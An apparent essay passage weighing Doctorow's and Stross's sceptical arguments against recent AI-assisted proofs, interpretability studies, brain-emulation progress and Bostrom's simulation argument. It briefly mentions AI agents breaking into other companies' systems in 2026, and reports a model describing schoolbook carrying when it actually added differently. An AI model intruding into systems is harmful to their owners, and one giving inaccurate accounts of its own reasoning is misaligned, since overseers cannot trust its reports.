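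This argument assumes much less than the 2020 columns did. It holds if AI does some jobs worse than the people it replaces and managers buy it anyway. Doctorow still kept the stronger claim about capability. Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, quotes him as saying that "all it does is calculate the most probable word to go next".

That description is incomplete and out of date. A language model does produce text one piece at a time, by giving each possible next piece a probability, but this doesn't explain what kind of computation sets the probabilities. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities no longer estimate what a person would have written next, because the training has shifted them towards whatever earns a high score, such as a correct proof.

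Miessler, a technologist who admires much of Doctorow's writing, called the talk "highly misguided". He objected to its treatment of AI as autocomplete, and to its expectation that employers who replace workers with AI will go back to human workers once the bubble bursts. He compared this to the economist Paul Krugman's dismissal of the internet in the 1990s. Miessler is right that a bubble is little evidence about the technology itself. Investors lost fortunes on British railways in the 1840s, but the railways remained in use. But his criticism doesn't address the argument about the radiologists. Even a very good AI misses some tumours, and a hospital could still arrange for one overworked person to take the blame.

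Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* followed on June 23, 2026. He told Ars Technica that he wrote it because he was sick of talking about AI, and that he now had to talk about it. Speaking to *Jacobin* that month, he treated the question of whether AI can do your job as unproductive, which is in some tension with the lecture's flat statement that it can't.

*Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum by a longtime fan who had just taken a course on AI safety, challenges Doctorow's cynicism about the AI safety movement. One section tries to refute the claim that AI risk is an invention, and the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 are good evidence against that claim. The reviewer drafted that section with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the reviewer a centaur in Doctorow's terms. Doctorow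 and the safety researchers have more in common than he allows, as the review's title suggests. A radiologist who approves scans too fast to read them is both a badly treated worker and a danger to patients, and an engineer who has to approve an AI agent's code too fast to check it is likewise both badly treated and a danger to others.

### Ideas that nobody had written down

A minimum spanning tree is the least expensive set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that will join a group of towns. Computer scientists had one method that runs in time almost proportional to the size of the network, and another that runs in fully proportional time but makes random choices. For decades, nobody could reach proportional time without randomness. On November 23, 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman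 and Junkai Song, gave a method that does. The practical gain is tiny, because the almost proportional method's extra factor stays below 5 for any network that could exist. The result is interesting because of where its ideas came from.

The three computer scientists wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked, simplified and clarified the work. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) adds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife, who works in the same field, had spent about two years on the problem.

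A result from October suggests that such ideas need not come from a bigger search. Mathematicians have long wanted to know how many colours it takes to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. The answer was known to lie between 5 and 7. The proof that four colours are too few relied on an arrangement of 1,581 points, later cut to 509. OpenAI's model raised the lower limit to 6 by proving that any colouring with five colours would imply another with more orderly properties, and then that no such orderly colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied orderly colourings before, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colourings. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, the computer scientist William Gasarch (2026) wrote "I was wrong" about his assumption that the model had searched cleverly for a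 larger arrangement.

These results are hard to reconcile with Doctorow's horse-breeding analogy. In 2020 he expected better statistics to yield better classification, but in these cases machine learning has produced new and correct arguments in fields where good ideas were scarce.

The most famous case involved much more human help. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Around a large number *n*, roughly one number in ln *n* (the natural logarithm of *n*) is prime, and adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by not much more than the square root of *n*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

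On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The communities confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiles and proves it. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

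Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had combined two different ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. An earlier proof of a related theorem had used a device that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it by applying a known transformation repeatedly, about √*X* times for primes up to *X*. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would "make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs".

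Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of deep learning's best-known critics, was impressed by the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis but unconvinced by what people inferred from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that a general intelligence would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. He compared the moment to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by brute force and little else followed.

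Marcus is right about the guidance, but the comparison with Deep Blue is poor. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas general-purpose models produced this result, the colouring proof and the spanning-tree method. Not all the results depend on months of expert help, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a roundup of reactions, cites *Quanta*'s report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

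Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have named the solution of a Millennium problem as the time to panic. He complains that sceptics now shrug at each such event and ask to be woken for the next. Doctorow doesn't quite do this, since he never named a feat that machine learning could not manage. That also makes his claim about comprehension hard to refute, because a determined defender can always say that the latest result didn't take real comprehension.

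### The smith gets a gauge

Doctorow's comparison with pistons has lasted better than the one with horses. Marcus explains why by pointing out that Claude and Alpöge had Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, which people had spent years building. Few other fields have anything like it. In Doctorow's terms, Lean is a gauge that shows the smith at once which pistons to throw away, and hammering is a good way to make pistons if each blow takes almost no effort and the gauge is never wrong.

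Whatever checks the results has to be extremely accurate. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and the checker wrongly passes 1% of the failures. About ten bad results then pass for every good one, so a result that passes is still about 91% likely to be wrong. A person checking a business plan or a medical argument makes mistakes far more than 1% of the time.

Small errors add up when a model has no way to detect them. A hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 97% of the time, with errors occurring at random, would answer the same question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time. It would complete a task of twenty equally easy steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

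Such a model could manage every step of a job and still be "halting and unreliable" over the whole job, like the blacksmith's engine. Marcus similarly considers current AI too untrustworthy for many applications.

Doctorow's claim that machine learning can't know when it is making a mistake also has some support. Mowshowitz shows a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05%, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude's worst error, as it recognised afterwards, was failing to suspect that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. But people on the forecasting site Metaculus also did badly. A week before the proof was announced, they still expected it in about 2035.

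Doctorow compared machine learning to a smith's hammering and thought it would have to be abandoned altogether. In mathematics, researchers kept machine learning and added a way to check its results, which was enough. Whether this will be enough elsewhere depends on how many human activities have a similar check. Software has tests, but they catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, and diplomatic negotiation has no such check at all.

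### Is there a theory inside?

A machine could pass every test of capability and still work by correlation alone. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share, follow and gain insight from, so in their view 17 million lines of code don't qualify. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, also thinks mathematicians won't be satisfied until they have reconstructed the ideas themselves, which he expects to take years. (In the title, he mocks a 2021 description of language models as machines that string likely words together without meaning.) But a definition that requires human understanding can't settle whether the machine understood anything. If anything, the case is awkward for Doctorow, who treated comprehension as something that people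 have and machines lack.

Researchers can look directly for a model of the world inside a neural network, because they can read and change the network's internal numbers while it runs. In the classic experiment, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They found that they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model was using something like a picture of the board, which it had learned from correlations between moves.

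In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did similar work on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found internal activity that represented Texas, which led to the answer Austin. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. A system that had only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin" would have had no middle step to replace.

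The same research also showed that the model could misdescribe how it reached an answer. It added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

In other experiments, networks learned less than a theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets until it predicted orbits very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy if the network had discovered Newton's law of gravity, but its answers implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They also found that Othello models often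 kept track of just enough of the board to tell which moves were legal.

The planets are a good example of what Doctorow meant by an approximation of comprehension. Ancient astronomers also predicted the planets' positions well using circles upon circles, though they had the causes wrong. But the Othello and Dallas experiments contradict his claim that machine learning is theory-free by nature. What a network learns seems to depend on what its training rewards. A fragment of a theory is enough to predict the next move or the next point on an orbit, and networks often learn no more than that. Fragments are less likely to be enough for harder and more varied tasks, since it is difficult to see how a patchwork of them could produce a proof that passes every check. This is an inference from results, though, because nobody has yet examined the internals of a model of the kind that worked on the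 Riemann hypothesis and found out what it has learned about prime numbers.

### Consciousness

None of these experiments shows that a machine has experiences. A model can keep track of an Othello board without experiencing anything. The nearest thing to relevant evidence comes from tests of whether a model can detect its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey inserted the activity for a particular concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Reporting on internal states does not require consciousness, since a fault detector in a car engine does it too, and Lindsey did not take his results as proof that the models were conscious.

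Doctorow may therefore be right that consciousness won't emerge from better statistics, but progress in mathematics is not evidence either way. Whether he is right depends on what consciousness is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think it is a kind of information processing, in which case a sufficiently advanced network might be conscious even if nobody intended it to be. Others think it requires a living body, and if they are right, no software will be conscious, however much it comprehends.

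## Can a mind be copied into a computer, and would it do well there?

Naam fully believes that mind uploading is possible, and presents it as a way round the problem of designing a mind, since people could copy one that already works. Stross wrote in 2011 that uploading is "not obviously impossible" unless you think mind and body are two separate kinds of thing. Neither based his doubts on the idea that consciousness requires a living body, in which case uploading would fail or would produce a program that only behaves like a person. Stross's second argument against the singularity is mostly about what would follow from uploading. He expected a religious war over the soul, thought the body would be harder to copy than the mind, and doubted that people would make much use of a life inside a computer.

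### From a brain to a program

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe a procedure that researchers are now developing on small animals. For a person, it would go roughly as follows:

1. While the brain is alive, researchers record which neurons fire, when, and in response to what.
2. After death, they treat the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
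3. They cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
4. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of all the connections between the neurons.
5. Programmers represent each neuron with equations, and adjust the numbers in them until the model neurons fire as the real ones did.
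6. A computer runs all the neurons together, linked to a robotic or simulated body.

Preserving a brain with chemicals permanently stops it working, and slicing it destroys it. Naam described a machine, built at Harvard by his friend Kenneth Hayworth, that cut plastic-hardened brain tissue into slices 30 nanometres thick. A newer version used a beam of ions to burn the tissue away 5 nanometres at a time. Naam thought such scans were detailed enough to map all the wiring in one person's brain, but making the map "is guaranteed to be fatal". The best scanners that leave the brain intact couldn't make out anything smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons, and he saw no sign that they would show single synapses within a century. Nobody can make the electronic parts needed to replace a living brain piece by piece, as philosophers have imagined surgeons doing.

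Naam thought a fatal scan might not bother someone who was already dying. The upload would remember being that person, and it could have backups and move to faster hardware. But the same file could also run on two computers. Both programs would remember the patient's childhood, and they can't both be the patient, so the memories alone don't show that the patient survived.

Imitating a person is much easier than copying one. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might reproduce their style and opinions convincingly, but if you asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either recall the event or say it had no memory of it.

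### Naam's date for a human brain

Naam estimated when computers would be fast enough. He started from an IBM simulation about as large as a cat's brain, with 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses. It ran on 147,456 processors and took about 600 seconds to simulate one second of activity. (Naam credited it to the Blue Brain project, but it came from a different group, and Blue Brain's director, Henry Markram, publicly denounced the comparison with a cat.)

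Naam estimated that a human brain has about 62 times as many neurons, so running one in real time would take about 62 × 600, or about 37,000, times as much computing power. He assumed that computers get 100 times faster every ten years, and at that rate the increase would take about 23 years. Counting from 2014 gives 2037, in the middle of his range of 2035 to 2040.

So far this forecast looks good. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. At Naam's rate of improvement, that gap would close around 2034. The Fudan model also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few. If the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of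 synapses, the date moves to 2038 or 2039, still within his range. The main uncertainty is whether moving data between chips, which took up much of the Fudan machine's time, will improve as fast as calculation.

But the main obstacle turned out to be a lack of data about the brain, not computing speed. The Fudan researchers had no wiring diagram of a human brain, so they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one of the authors, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Yet there is still no good emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Researchers have never recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, and then only for a few minutes.

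*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) therefore names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A review described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* similarly concluded that a digital brain's accuracy depends on how much of the living brain people can measure. Naam had recognized that simulating a brain and mapping it were different problems, but he gave a date only for simulation.

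### How much of a brain has anyone mapped?

When Naam wrote, the roundworm was the only animal with a complete connectome. The largest complete connectome is now that of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced this connectome on September 3. It covers the brain and nerve cord and includes more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The table combines these figures with those of Zanichelli and colleagues and of Schons.

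| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in ten animals |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord, male and female |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 (brain) | Whole brain imaged; correction under way |
| Mouse | 70 million (brain) | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons; mostly uncorrected |
| Human | 86 billion (brain) | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 neurons; 104 fully corrected |

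The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human sample is less than a millionth of a human brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a complete map by 2033.

Correcting the software's mistakes has been the most expensive part. A person can need 40 hours or more to correct one mouse neuron, so a whole mouse brain would take about 1.4 million working years. PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google released in 2025, cuts that work about 80-fold, which would still leave about 17,500 years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion and take up to 17 years. Schons now estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but he assumes software will soon do nearly all the correcting.

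Schons multiplies the mouse figure by about a thousand to estimate that a human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for small animals today. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects about $1 by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human connectome to $86 billion. Before compression, the images of a human brain would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

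A map is only one part of an emulation. If researchers first succeed with an insect or a fish, Schons thinks a human emulation could arrive in the late 2040s, though he allows that it could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes it as inevitable and probably a few decades away. Hayworth, whose machine impressed Naam, is more pessimistic and expects a human upload to take many decades, perhaps centuries. With estimates this far apart, Stross's advice not to count on uploading within one's lifetime still makes sense. But people who were in their twenties when he gave it could be alive in the late 2040s, and Schons finds it plausible that his readers will live to see the first human brain running on a computer.

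### What the maps leave out

Naam worried that a simulation with perfect wiring might still lack something a mind needs. IBM's model neurons added up their inputs and fired, but they had no receptors, the molecules that serotonin, dopamine and many drugs attach to. He asked whether such a brain could get drunk on virtual wine or feel better on an antidepressant. The model left out glial cells, which biologists long thought merely supported neurons but which also seem to matter for thinking. It also left out the electric fields through which a neuron can affect a neighbour it has no synapse with. In the comments under his own essay, Stross suspected that the physical layout of the connections also matters.

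Naam still thought uploading might work. Engineers simulate bridges accurately without simulating every molecule, and the same may be true of brains. He thought people would find out only by trying. He planned to let somebody else go first, because early uploads might have a mental illness or a flaw too subtle to notice.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues left these things out when they turned the connectome of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, into a working model. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault 2026) explains how little the model includes beyond the connectome. Let *A*<sub>ij</sub> be the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if they inhibit it. Whenever *j* fires, it pushes the voltage of *i* up or down by an amount proportional to *w* × *A*<sub>ij</sub>, where *w* is a single number for the whole brain that the researchers chose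 by trial and error. Between pushes the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and if it reaches a threshold, *i* fires. Every neuron has the same threshold and leaks at the same rate.

The model had no glial cells, no electric fields and no detailed receptors. But when the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that drive feeding, much as it does in a real fly. The wiring was nearly enough to reproduce this response, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to simulate a brain without modeling every detail.

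The virtual fly brain is weaker evidence about people. Schons notes that most of it was silent during the test, so that it wouldn't interfere. Mineault explains that flies are a favourable case because their wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and produces most of what they do. Much more depends on learning in a mammal's cortex. An upload is supposed to keep what a person has learned, but a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons without their exact strength.

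Nobody yet knows how to read memories from such a map. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, runs a journal club for a campaign that offers a $100,000 prize. The prize is for the first true demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain, and it was still unclaimed in December 2025.

With small animals, researchers can fill some of the gaps by recording the living brain. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 86 billion in a human brain 200 times a second would take nearly a million times as many measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, but that researchers can study dead tissue for as long as they need. The team therefore wants to learn from worms, flies and fish how to infer a neuron's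 behaviour from its shape and molecules, and then apply this to larger brains.

Expansion microscopy may partly answer Naam's question about receptors. Researchers soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to up to twenty times its normal size. An ordinary microscope can then show the synapses, and dyes can show which receptors are where. But Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which of these details an emulation needs, and they list glial cells and the brain's many chemical signals among the unknowns. Naam's doubts are about as strong as they were in 2014, but they are now much easier to test. Google has released preliminary data on both the wiring and the activity of a single zebrafish, which researchers need to check whether one predicts the other.

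Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. A generic brain could be very useful for studying mental illness, but it would not help someone who hoped to survive death.

### Bodies

Stross strongly suspected that the hardest part of uploading "won't be the mind part, but the body and its interactions with its surroundings". In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's engineers joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program feeds sensations from the body into the brain model, works out the response, and moves the body.

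The connection between the brain model and the virtual body is very limited. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from a fly's brain, and the engineers used only a handful of them. They set by hand how strongly each one affects movement, such as the speed of a turn. The brain model steers the fly, but a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. What the virtual fly sees also has little influence on what it does.

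Hayworth called the video misleading and thinks a true upload of a fly is still years to decades away. In September, hobbyists connected the new male connectome to video games, and Mineault told his readers that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained so heavily on one track that it could not play others, and it made little use of visual input. Mineault thinks that completing the full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still an unsolved research problem.

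The wiring of real flies helps to explain the difficulty. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a wiring map, or connectome, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how a female fly's nervous system connects to her body. The neurons that control a muscle or an organ mostly get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. These local loops probably drive most actions, while the brain's cognitive regions influence them only weakly. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the map, described earlier connectomes as "kind of a brain in a vat". Stross had already written in 2011 that people did not evolve to be "brains in a vat".

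If the anatomy is a good guide, which researchers have yet to test by experiment, he was right that a copied brain would lack much of what produces behaviour. It is less clear that the body is the hardest part, because the simulated fly body is already good, while the brain model still lacks learning, hormones and most of the effects of hunger. People with almost total paralysis also keep their minds, although their brains still receive hormones and sensations from a living body. An upload might be happy to have a ready-made controller do its walking, as one does for Eon's fly.

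The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that humans have an inborn attachment to other living things, which he called biophilia. Stross gave this as another reason that people belong in bodies, since he thought it would keep drawing uploaded people back to the real world, "or to simulations indistinguishable from it". The second possibility weakens his argument, because an upload that could walk in a convincing simulated forest would have no need to come back. The research on flies doesn't address this question. An upload could perhaps remove this longing from itself, but it would then be less like the person who died to make it.

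### A diver among dolphins

Moravec thought uploads would face strong pressure to edit themselves. Stross quotes from "Pigs in Cyberspace", a 1993 essay in which Moravec imagines that computers fill most of the inhabited universe, and copied people live in them alongside programs designed for that environment. A human mind would understand only things that resemble physical objects, so the system would have to turn all data into things the person could see or handle, and simulate a body to handle them with. Moravec compared the person to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. A few uploads might make a living from "human-flavored art", but many more would have an economic reason to remove the body, the scenery and the parts of the mind that need them.

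This is a good argument against uploading as a way of staying human, but an odd one against the singularity, because the dolphins in Moravec's story are superhuman programs that have taken over most of the universe.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that unmodified uploads would probably not be competitive in the long run, but he thought this did little to answer the questions that matter, such as whether uploads will arrive before powerful hand-coded AI and, if so, how long nearly unmodified ones would dominate. Horses could not compete with engines in the long run either, but for thousands of years there were no engines. If uploads came first, a world of fast, copyable human workers might last long enough to change society profoundly.

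Hanson's logic is sound, but AI has come before uploads. AI agents already do research tasks that would take a person hours, while the most advanced brain model can feed and groom like a fly. As Hanson expected, nobody coded those agents by hand, but he left open the possibility that AI built another way would come first.

Emulations would also be expensive. Schons estimates that a human emulation would need about 20,000 GPUs and might still run slower than a living brain. At $2 per GPU per hour, a single uploaded worker would cost $40,000 an hour. At Naam's rate of improvement, this would fall to $400 in ten years and $4 in twenty, but AI models would get cheaper over the same period. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work, and that they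 would be valuable mainly if a worldwide moratorium on AI gave them time to catch up.

A believer could answer that the order hardly matters, since a superintelligence would soon work out how to upload people. Schons doubts that even very capable AI would speed up the work that much. The procedure has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry. This is the same kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described for AI research. It makes instant uploading implausible but doesn't rule out a much faster schedule than today's.

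Moravec's point that uploads would be clumsy beside AIs matters only to uploads that have to earn a living. Retired people don't compete for work. They live on savings, pensions or support from their families. An upload with enough money could likewise remain clumsy for as long as the money lasted and the AIs respected its property.

### Would religions fight it?

Stross predicted "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading becomes widespread. In the comments under his essay, he explained why he thought believers would find uploading intolerable. If people have immortal souls, a scan either leaves the soul behind and produces a soulless imitation, which believers would call killing, or traps the soul in a box where God cannot reach it, which they would call blasphemy. If there is no soul and the connectome is all that matters, everyone's dead relatives have ceased to exist.

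Several readers replied that he underestimated how well religions adapt. One pointed out that plenty of people accept modern medicine and still go on pilgrimages to Lourdes. Another thought that no soul could be trapped beyond the reach of an all-powerful God. A reader who believes in an immortal soul wrote that intelligent beings without one pose no fundamental problem for Christianity, since Christians had long discussed the question in connection with dwarfs and other mythical creatures.

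The readers have the stronger argument about doctrine. Stross claimed that uploading "implicitly refutes" the immortal soul, but a believer who regards the upload as a soulless imitation already expects it to talk exactly as the dead person did, so no conversation with it could prove that believer wrong. People might still fight over uploading, because holy wars don't require a sound argument. Secular countries could also go ahead while religious ones objected.

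Stross predicted that opponents would say uploading kills people, as opponents of abortion say abortion does, and the details of the procedure make this prediction more plausible. As long as mapping the brain means fixing and slicing it, they will be right about any patient who is alive when the procedure starts. A clinic that accepted only the dead would be doing something closer to organ donation, which most major religions permit.

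So far, people have had only a virtual fly to object to. The September demonstrations made some people uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that the hobbyists were torturing the fly. Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The worry was about suffering rather than the soul, so it is closer to what Stross wrote about shutting down a conscious program than to what he wrote about a holy war.

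## Does the simulation argument give anyone a reason to change their life?

A computer that could run a copied mind could also run people who had never lived anywhere else, and Stross's third argument is about the possibility that we are such people. He counted Bostrom's paper on the subject, along with the work of Vinge and Moravec, among the sources of singularity fiction. He also thought the simulation argument built on uploading, since both assume that a mind can run on a computer. But the argument doesn't need a singularity. Bostrom wrote that it works equally well if the necessary technology takes hundreds of thousands of years to develop.

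### Three alternatives and a formula

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history.
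3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

He uses the term "ancestor simulation" for a simulation of humankind's whole mental history, and he assumes that the people in it would be conscious if the program copied the workings of their brains in enough detail.

Let *f*<sub>P</sub> be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, *f*<sub>I</sub> the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and *N*<sub>I</sub> the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of human-like minds that live in simulations is:

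*f*<sub>sim</sub> = (*f*<sub>P</sub> × *f*<sub>I</sub> × *N*<sub>I</sub>) / (*f*<sub>P</sub> × *f*<sub>I</sub> × *N*<sub>I</sub> + 1)

The 1 stands for the original history, which each civilisation lives through once. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand runs ancestor simulations, so *f*<sub>P</sub> × *f*<sub>I</sub> is 0.001, and each runs a million. Multiplying 0.001 by a million gives 1,000, so the fraction is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The fraction can stay well below 1 only if *f*<sub>P</sub> or *f*<sub>I</sub> is close to zero or *N*<sub>I</sub> is small.

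Bostrom thought *N*<sub>I</sub> would be enormous. He estimated that an ancestor simulation would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, though the figures he multiplies together give about ten times as many. He cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. Even at the top of the corrected range, such a computer could finish a million ancestor simulations in about 15 seconds.

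The last step applies the fraction of simulated minds to your own case. If 99.9% of minds like yours live in simulations, and you know nothing that indicates whether you do, Bostrom says you should be 99.9% confident that you live in one. He compares this to a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects. If you haven't been tested for it, your chance of carrying it is the percentage of people who do.

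The argument doesn't establish which of the three propositions is true. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among them, and in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) he gives the third a "substantial probability" but no number. Someone who expects humanity to die out can accept the argument and carry on as before. The argument is more awkward for singularitarians who look forward to a posthuman future full of simulated worlds, because they should conclude that we are probably in one already.

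### Would they bother with us?

Stross had a "sneaking suspicion" that anyone able to create an ancestor simulation wouldn't focus on ancestors as primitive as us, which amounts to backing Bostrom's second proposition. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that only a tiny fraction of our distant descendants would be interested in simulating us. But he thought the key question was how that fraction, multiplied by the vast number of descendants, compares with the number of ancestors who actually lived. The formula shows how much this matters:

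| Civilisations that run ancestor simulations | Simulations each one runs | Human-like minds in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% |

If interest in running ancestor simulations were a thousand times rarer, but those still interested ran a thousand times as many, the total would be the same. Bostrom's definition also makes Stross's case harder to make, because a civilisation counts as interested if it contains even a few individuals who want to run ancestor simulations and have the resources to do so. Hardly anyone today cares how Bronze Age farmers ploughed, but some archaeologists build replica ploughs and test them. And if a million simulations take 15 seconds, even a brief interest in us would be enough to produce them.

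However, Hanson's reply depends on there being many descendants who make their own choices. If a hard takeoff left a single machine in charge of everything, and it had no interest in the past, there would be no eccentric minority to run simulations, and *f*<sub>I</sub> really could be close to zero. Bostrom concluded that if the second proposition is true, posthuman societies won't contain wealthy, independent people with human-like desires who are free to act on them. Stross's suspicion is therefore most plausible after a hard takeoff, which he thought we would never see.

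### Would they think it wrong?

Stross also asked whether simulating a world whose conscious inhabitants commit genocide is itself an act of genocide. If it is, nobody should run an accurate simulation of human history. But people do many things they shouldn't, so the objection makes it less likely that we live in a simulation only to the extent that it deters people from running one.

A ban would have to be almost completely effective. In the first example, there were 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. A ban that prevented 99.9% of them would leave one for every real history, so half of all human-like minds would still live in simulations. To bring the share down to 1%, the ban would have to prevent 99.999%. Bostrom thought this would require civilisations to agree that running such simulations was immoral and also to have a social structure able to enforce the ban.

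The genocides in our history are some evidence against the idea that we live in a simulation run by people who share Stross's scruples, since such people might allow only simulations without genocide. This evidence doesn't count against a simulation run by people who have no scruples.

### Untestable is not false

The simulation hypothesis seemed unfalsifiable to Stross, "at least by the inmates". Bostrom answers in the FAQ that the simulators could make a window pop up in front of you, announcing that you live in a simulation. Such a window would confirm the hypothesis, but not seeing one is hardly the evidence against it that falsification requires.

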